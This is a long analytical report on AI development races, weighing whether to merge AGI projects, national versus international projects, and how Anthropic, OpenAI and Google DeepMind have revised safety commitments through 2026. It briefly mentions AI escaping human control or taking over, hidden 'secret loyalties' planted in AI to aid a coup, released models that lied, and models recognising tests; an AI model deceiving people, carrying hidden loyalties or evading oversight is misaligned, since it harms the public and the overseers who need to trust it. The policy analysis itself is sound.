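A firm can also make the race safer by convincingly committing to spend more on safety and move more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond this way to a small slowdown only if the prize is large enough compared with a lab's other value. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but it must be more than three times that other value with three labs and more than eight times with four. If Gan is right, a careful lab that slows down is more likely to be followed when it has one rival than when it has several.

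Governments could make such a commitment themselves by funding a public AGI project that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances, partly because private firms respond by becoming more careful. The Harris School reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. But a public project also adds a competitor, so it helps only if it really is cautious, and ministers who had funded it might find it hard to let it fall behind its rivals.

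The assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits a merger fairly well, since the merged labs would keep their chips, but it fits less well when a new company raises money that would otherwise have gone into housing or shares. The results also cover only the danger from AGI itself, not what a monopolist might do with an AGI that works perfectly.

### Racing at home

Hadshar and Davidson agree that one Western project would mean less racing among Western developers, but doubt the difference would be large. Teams inside a single project can race one another, and governments can regulate separate companies. Competition can also encourage safety, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

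The effect of a merger therefore depends on what regulators could achieve without one. One commenter on the post expected regulation to go badly and argued that any rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation anyway, because some central body would decide who could train which models. A co-author replied that centralisation should mean one project doing all the pre-training, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. Companies that need a licence for each large training run still have separate owners, and none of them has sole control of the most capable AI. The White House accord of September 2026, which sets no penalties, is far weaker than a licensing system.

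The same author and commenter also disagreed about the race to the top. The author thought one responsible lab could change the behaviour of all the others by finding a reliable way to make AI safe, or by proving that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. On this view, five projects, two of which had found a safe method, would be better than one project with a 40% chance of having found one. The commenter replied that for this to work, companies would have to give valuable secrets to their competitors, and that they had shared little of the safety research that mattered to their products.

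By the time the author and the commenter returned to the argument in 2025, companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers, including the commenter, had used them anyway because they were more capable. Both took this as modest evidence against relying on customers to demand safety. Other conversations had also made the author more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

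### Racing with China

A longer lead over China would reduce racing only if China didn't respond. In the earlier example, merging three American labs increased their lead from 6 months to 16. But if China also merges its labs and speeds up by the same factor, it finishes in 17 months instead of 30, only three and a half months after the American project. That lead is shorter than the original 6 months, and both countries reach AGI much sooner.

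Hadshar and Davidson expect a response of this sort because Chinese leaders would see how much AGI matters if the United States pooled all its AGI development. China might also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even if the US lead grew, American leaders might not use it to be careful. If they had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it politically difficult to stop just before building AGI.

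The merged project might be slow anyway. In the example, the gain from pooling computers would disappear if bureaucracy made the project a little over 40% less productive. Managers of a large laboratory make thousands of decisions about hiring, research and software, and one commenter doubted that a central project would make them as well as the best of several competing companies. Another commenter thought a merger might instead speed up AGI, because a monopolist could charge customers more and pay researchers less.

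Several commenters saw slowness as an advantage. One thought the most important consideration was that centralisation would probably slow progress massively, citing nuclear fusion as an example. In the 1960s many groups were trying different fusion reactors. Supporters of one design, the tokamak, then persuaded governments to concentrate funding on a few very large machines, and progress became extremely slow. Others in the discussion thought fusion had been held back by the need for better magnets and electronics. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a poor comparison because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it began, so there was little existing work for it to slow down.

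Fusion also illustrates a drawback of centralisation. If the commenter is right, the favoured design may have kept funding from better ones for half a century. An AGI project that committed early to one method could likewise keep funding from a safer one. One author also objected that bureaucracy slows everything, including safety work, when what matters is having time and competent people at the most dangerous stage.

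A long lead may be hard to keep. An article in Lawfare argues that competitors rapidly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so racing ahead often speeds them up. The merged project could slow the copying by publishing nothing and selling no access to its best models, but that would widen its lead over everyone else.

### Security

Hadshar and Davidson think it would be harder to steal the weights of a single project, since it would have more money for security and probably help from the government. But China would have more reason to try, and might start sooner, before the defences were ready. A crash programme could also employ far more people than the labs it replaced. In their example, three labs with 100 employees each become a central project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy or make a mistake.

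Some commenters objected that a central project might attract more attacks because it was building more capable models, so the fair comparison is between projects with equally capable models. On that basis, they expected one project to be more secure. Hadshar and Davidson largely accepted this, but thought China would still try harder to steal the same model from a national programme than from a company, because the programme would signal that the United States meant to dominate.

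They also pointed out that several labs only need to be secure enough, not as secure as a single lab would be. One of them expected that the US government could protect two to five projects from most attacks by hostile states. If that is right, security is a reason to have five labs instead of twenty, but not to go down to one.

### Too much power in one place

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A project with no Western competitor would have more resources than any lab has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill to detect wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI. It could keep the strongest model for its own use and sell a weaker one at a high price, because customers would have no alternative.

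A single project would probably also be closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson note that the president can closely supervise one project but not six. They fear that this closeness would make a coup easier. Someone could give the AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards a small group's interests, and few independent experts would be able to find them. If the same AI helped to run the army and the civil service, that group might take permanent control.

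*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum essay, warns that central control could also lock in one set of values, possibly one that much of the world rejects, and could lead to institutional stagnation. Either could happen without a coup. For example, a well-meaning project could make a moral mistake that no competitor is strong enough to correct.

Supporters of a single project can propose safeguards, such as courts, inspectors, published risk reports, and limits on lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopolist's safeguards are only policies, which its leaders or the government could later abandon. They had seen no plan explaining what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

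Competition offers limited protection here too, because one lab could pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading lab to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of older models trained with about a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. These rules would need a government willing to enforce them against its most valuable company.

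Whether merging AI projects into one is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely an AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%. If the risk is 8% and a merger would cut it by a quarter, the merger lowers it by 2 percentage points. A 3-point rise in the risk of permanent dictatorship would then make the merger a mistake, assuming such a dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover. If the risk of takeover is 40%, the same merger lowers it by 10 points and looks worthwhile. One commenter objected that Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion rests on a low estimate of takeover risk, and that concentrated human power matters only if humans keep control. They replied that a merger could also raise the risk of takeover by provoking China.

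The case for a US-led project also depends on the current government. One commenter stopped weighing the advantages of such a project after concluding that the Trump administration would put someone in charge who didn't understand or care about the dangers. People who trust a particular administration might conclude the opposite, but the project would outlast the administration that started it.

Hadshar and Davidson don't consider a merger inevitable. The rising cost of training might leave fewer labs, but a second lab can still cover its costs if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it. A government worried about national security can also contract with several companies, as it does for weapons. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement probably matters more than the number of projects.

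### One project for the largest training runs

One of the more promising compromises from the LessWrong discussion is a single "Pre-Training Project" that would do all the large training runs and test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. It could also develop AI agents to help with its research, but it would do nothing else. More than five private companies would then adapt its models, build products and compete to sell them.

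Allowing only one organisation to increase the computing power behind a model would end the domestic race where it is most dangerous. Customers would still have a choice of suppliers. If the project obeyed its rules, it couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its AI to influence elections.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. All the companies would sell versions of one model, so a flaw from pre-training could reach every customer. The similarity of today's models already poses much the same risk. The project would also have each new model first and could use it in secret. Inspectors might count its chips and approve its training runs, but they would find it harder to tell whether an AI agent was doing safety research or planning a political campaign. The commenter who proposed the arrangement acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that the project's power could be reliably limited.

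### From companies to countries

Even a perfectly run American project would still face a race with China. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes countries facing much the same choice as companies. A government may hesitate to adopt safeguards that slow its own developers if it thinks other countries aren't adopting comparable ones. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two lowers the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would.

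Countries may also distrust each other more than companies do, which would mean more enmity in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose five labs with an enmity of 0.5 all know one another's capabilities and merge into two national projects. If enmity stays at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. If enmity rises to 1 because each country regards the other's victory as a catastrophe, the risk stays at 67%. A national project with a very large lead could be more careful than this average suggests.

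In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Merging the labs for that purpose would end the race between companies by making them all join a race between states. A government could instead merge the labs mainly to make AI safe, but Hadshar and Davidson thought this much less likely because American politicians talked so often about beating China.

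In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) questions whether a national race is worth winning. Supporters of racing fear that a rival that builds AGI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung replies that the winner might not gain such an advantage, and that racing would increase the risk of nuclear instability and make safety research less likely to succeed. Fear of domination is also a reason to cooperate, since an agreement that stops either country from dominating protects both.

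One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that the case for merging American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the case for merging American projects with each other. The US government can regulate a race among its own companies, but no government can regulate a race between the United States and China. However, a joint project would lose most of the security benefits because China would be inside it. Each country might also run its own secret project and supply it with ideas from its staff at the joint one. Hadshar and Davidson thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree.

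### Sharing a project among countries

A multinational laboratory could follow the example of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. Scientists would work on one programme, and no member would own the results. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a coalition whose members would build several AGIs in step, training their models at the same time on separate computers. This would divide power among the members without letting any of them rush ahead, though a member that left would take a frontier model with it.

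A different precedent is Intelsat, which began in 1964 as an international consortium to own and run communications satellites. Members shared the income and voted largely in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the United States a majority. An AGI project on this model, which Hadshar discussed in an interview for Forethought, would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. American leaders might accept it because they would keep most control at first, and allies might join because they would get a vote, a share of the profits and access to the technology. Both groups would then have less reason to start a rival project.

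Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively concludes that an international project is both feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty in plain English to make the proposal concrete. The author expects the treaty's details to be wrong and has no current plans to continue the research. Proposals for an international project are therefore much less developed than the arguments over a national one.

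The voting rules could matter far more for AGI than they did for satellites. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if AGI made further AI progress extremely fast, the first project to build it might become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. An Intelsat-style majority for one country would give that country control of the new government, and countries outside the consortium would have no vote. Equal votes would spread power more widely, but the United States would have little reason to give up its lead for one vote among many.

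Leaving China out would make the consortium easier to form and its secrets easier to protect. It would also give China the strongest reason yet to build AGI first, since the winner might govern everyone else.

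## Whether written safety commitments have held

Successive versions of a lab's written safety policy show fairly clearly what it does when a promise becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented history, because the company published every version and a log of the changes. Anthropic has largely kept its promises to test models and publish the results. But in February 2026 it withdrew its most demanding promise, which was to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Its models had not yet reached the levels where stopping might have made it lose the race.

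### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, from conditional commitments, which are promises to take certain actions if a model reaches a stated level of danger. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would require the stricter safeguards of level 3. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models. It committed to pause if it could build a model before it had the matching safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

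The promise was meant to work inside the company as well as outside it. When a product can't launch until the safety team has finished, the product's managers have a reason to help that team. Anthropic says this pressure led it to develop classifiers against biological weapons to meet the level 3 standard. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because the classifiers were expensive and a launch depended on them.

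Even Anthropic's early promise had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic later described its old policy as applying regardless of what other developers did, which overlooks this footnote.

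### Small changes in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models noticeably more dangerous.

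Anthropic then lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could measure it with confidence. These changes were sensible, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one, but Anthropic had still responded to missing a rule by adopting an easier one. The same revision also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

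In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. In May it narrowed its level 3 security standard. The only insiders the standard had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to trick the public model than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may well be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put the standard into practice.

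### The February 2026 rewrite

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first of two thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

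The first of Anthropic's three reasons was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing them didn't show the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.

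Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly and were now more interested in competitiveness. And it doubted that one company could provide the safeguards it would need next. The research organisation RAND had said that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It withdrew the promise openly instead, which was better than keeping it in name only.

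Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was changing its promise because of a dilemma it expected to face.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, it recommends that any developer with AI that can automate AI research make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal the system to cause a catastrophe, that even a malicious chief executive couldn't misuse it, and that the AI has no dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security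 research, log and analyse all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding ways round its own safeguards. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

Three new practices go with this division:

- **A safety roadmap.** Anthropic publishes goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy and grades its own progress. It calls them public goals, "not hard commitments".
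- **Risk reports.** Every three to six months Anthropic must describe the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.
- **External review.** Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine a risk report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

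Anthropic has met several roadmap goals. It launched its security research projects by April 2026 and finished an internal study of its data retention policies. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers. The goal required the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic paid to do the same work, and the company had been only moderately confident of achieving this by January 2027. A company can therefore take a goal seriously even if it isn't binding, but none of these goals required Anthropic to hold back a model.

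The risk reports are fairly candid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A provision that could prove more important applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly because its own share of the danger is small beside its rivals'. In that case, the chief executive can't approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must approve it too.

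### The clauses about competitors

Anthropic's rewritten policy still requires delay in some circumstances, described in Appendix A. These circumstances depend on who else has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close** | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
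| **There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument** | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors | Yes, until it does |
| **There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost** | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise to use a lead for safety means little while the leading labs are a few points apart on the public indexes. It also lapses as soon as a rival catches up, much as the leader's caution does in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

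Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. Suppose each competitor independently has a 70% chance of being able to show Anthropic that it has contained the risk. The promise would then have a 49% chance of taking effect with two competitors, but only 17% with five. Fewer AGI projects would therefore make the promise more useful.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. But Coxon and Marks described the race this way from inside Anthropic, and the pressure to cut corners is strongest under these conditions.

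There is still a good argument for conditional promises. A public promise to match careful rivals encourages them to be careful too, as in the repeated two-lab game. But such a promise works only if labs can see what their rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now lets the company go ahead when the evidence is uncertain. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so doubt counted in favour of more safeguards. Appendix A now requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about other companies.

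### Five months of revisions

Anthropic has revised the new policy four times. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, since nothing had ever stopped it from pausing. Later that month it strengthened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review and veto the choice of reviewers.

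A revision in May made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of a few hundred in the world. It is hard to say whether the new threshold is stricter overall.

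Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. It requires the company to disclose when it has removed something from a public risk report. It also requires the company to give the full report to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with ordinary clearance as before. The remaining staff get a version with a few things removed. Anthropic said the full report might contain secrets too sensitive for a growing company to circulate widely, but the change also means fewer people are in a position to object.

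The threshold for automated AI research has changed most. In February it was the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said in April that it meant the rate. If models' effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year, while doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less.

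Under the July version, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI, on a trend that seems likely to accelerate further. AI making up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count. For example, if a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and AI tools doubled it again, the overall rate would be unchanged, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

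### A threshold arrives

Four months later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, which counts against the suspicion that it was moving the threshold out of reach. In a filing to prospective shareholders on 10 November 2026, the company wrote that it had based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic had published a report a day earlier saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

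In the months before, it was hard to judge whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold of a twofold acceleration. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's evaluators, who read a private version, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that it was 1.97. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Nobody could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet under a strict conditional commitment that difference would decide whether a company had to stop.

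Without METR's outside review, the public would not have known how close the figure was. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but it means racing pressure leads the company to withhold evidence that would reassure the public, and outsiders cannot check a determination that rests on forecasts.

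Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan calls for the logging, security research and testing described earlier, and its duties to delay still depend on its competitors' position. In the filing, the company said it was "evaluating the implications". Less than three weeks later, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's recent steps voluntary. Anthropic seems to have done more here than its written policy required, though it can end a voluntary pause at any time.

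### Was the policy ever binding?

Critics of the February rewrite charge, with some grounds, that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding while it was useful to do so. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued in a post titled "RSPs are pauses done right" that pressing labs to adopt such policies was a more realistic way to get a pause than demanding one immediately. Anyone who campaigned less for a law or took a job at Anthropic because of that argument relied on a promise that lasted less than two and a half years.

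Anthropic replies, correctly, that it always intended the policy to be "a living document", and the early versions explained how it could change. The policy bound Anthropic's managers only until the board amended it. Under the current version, the board still approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice of a weaker promise. A rule that no weakening could take effect for six months would make the policy far more credible, because the company couldn't drop a promise as soon as it became hard to keep.

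Anthropic's more substantial defence is that a promise protects very little if nobody else keeps it. This is partly right but overstated, since in Gan's model one lab slowing down alone achieved about a quarter of what all three could achieve by slowing down together. The old promise also did some good without ever being used, because, as Williams and Freund argued in their assessment for GovAI, it put Anthropic's reputation at stake.

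### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two closest rivals had already made their promises depend on what other developers did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

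Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless every developer with dangerous models applies them, and said that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't list steps it would have to take first.

All three leading labs' safety policies thus take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's wording is stronger in one respect, because its requirements stand until it takes a public step to lower them, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has evidence about its competitors. But OpenAI's clause lets its standards fall towards those of the least careful company, while Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors can only raise its standards. If a rival releases a dangerous model with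 almost no safeguards, OpenAI can keep only slightly stronger ones and still meet the requirement to be more protective than the rival. The requirement not to raise overall risk may not prevent this, because a second dangerous model adds less danger once one is freely available.

### Shorter tests

The best-known reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet a May launch date. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff.

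In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

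Automation can save time, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a company that has tested several similar models knows where to look for problems. But automation is less help with dangers that people discover by using a model for weeks. A short test amounts to cutting corners only if the lab's own staff think it needs to be longer, as some of OpenAI's evidently did. Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed sources. Their reports also cover only a handful of models at one company, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

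### Why promises weaken

In February 2026, Anthropic cited competition, unclear thresholds and missing regulation, each of which could explain a weaker promise. Competition and missing regulation are closely related, because a lab needs a law to bind its rivals only if it fears losing to them. A lab with no rivals would still face unclear thresholds.

There is plenty of evidence that the thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic redefined the one for automated research twice in five months, and METR's figure of 1.97 would have been awkward under any definition. This difficulty explains why a lab might rewrite the conditions for a pause, but not why it would drop the pause, since a lab that doesn't know whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous. Anthropic did this when it applied level 3 safeguards without being sure they were necessary.

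Promises that are easy to measure offer a better test. The time between handing a model to testers and releasing it is easy to count, so if OpenAI's tests shrank from months to days, vague definitions don't explain the change. If labs keep clear promises even when they are burdensome, the difficulty of measurement is probably the main problem. If they keep only the easy promises, clear or not, competition is the likelier cause. Anthropic's record suggests competition. It kept publishing reports and running its classifiers, which it could manage, but gave up the duty to stop, which it might not have been able to keep. Mowshowitz found the same division in Anthropic's October prospectus, which accepted outside evaluators but committed the company to slowing down only if the rest of the industry did.

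Board papers could also help by showing whether managers first proposed a weaker rule after a confusing test result or after a rival's launch. Outsiders rarely see such documents, though a court or a regulator could demand them. A company that revises its rules because of problems with its own measurements should tighten them about as often as it loosens them. Anthropic's revisions since February include both kinds of change, but the February rewrite removed many more duties to delay than it added.

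If a lab dropped its commitment to pause because regulation was missing, it could show this by naming the law that would lead it to restore the commitment. Anthropic writes that outside bodies should decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough, but it hasn't promised to restore its duty to pause once a particular law passes. If the lack of a law is the obstacle, making that promise would put Anthropic at no disadvantage today.

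## Whether labs have given up speed or revenue for safety

A lab's written policy is weaker evidence of its priorities than how it acts when restraint would mean losing speed or revenue. A lab may hold back without having promised to, or keep a promise that requires no sacrifice. Since 2022, labs have delayed, restricted or stopped work on several models and turned away some customers, though concern for safety is seldom the only possible explanation.

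### What counts as costly restraint

A lab's restraint is good evidence of its priorities if it meets four conditions. The lab must have chosen it freely, so a government-ordered delay doesn't count. The lab must have lost money, time or customers as a result. Rivals must have been able to take advantage, because a lab with no close competitor risks little by waiting. And a desire for publicity or a shortage of computing power must not explain the restraint equally well.

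Ruling out those other explanations is hardest. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells customers how capable it is. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. But some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), so they at least didn't think such talk was good for business. A lab without enough chips to serve a large model could also claim to be withholding it out of caution, and outsiders rarely know how many chips a lab has to spare.

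### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but held it back for most of a year and released it in March 2023. Amodei has since said that an early launch might have pushed other companies to release models without proper safety checks, NDTV reports. He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

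Anthropic wasn't forced to wait, and it gained little publicity from holding back a model that few people knew about. But hardly anyone predicted in mid-2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it did. Fear of starting a race also doesn't explain the whole delay, because ChatGPT had started one by December and Anthropic still took more than three months to launch Claude. Anthropic was a young company with no finished product, and it may have needed the time.

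### Refusing the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the US defence department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to drop those too, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military contracts.

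Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours.

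The contract was a small loss for Anthropic. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, roughly 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

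A judge's order in March limited the damage, and in August the same judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

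Refusing also brought Anthropic some business. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store that weekend. It had been 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, so the dispute doesn't explain the whole rise. A company that refuses to supply a model it considers unreliable for use in weapons also protects itself from blame if the model fails. But Amodei knew about Hegseth's threat when he refused, and he couldn't have counted on a surge of new users to make up for it. This case meets the four conditions better than any other.

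The effect of the refusal is less clear. The department accepted limits from OpenAI similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), although Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Anthropic's limits existed only in its contracts. The court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude.

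In the same statement, Amodei said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is a real cost, but cutting them off also fits the company's campaign to keep advanced chips out of China. In both cases Anthropic limited who could use Claude or what they could use it for, without slowing its development.

### Mythos Preview

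On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to a group of companies and other organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing (InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026)). The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The restriction was meant to give the partners time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Willison accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). According to WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, the programme included about 50 organisations and provided $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

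Anthropic announced no plan to sell the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 is a model of the same class with added safeguards.

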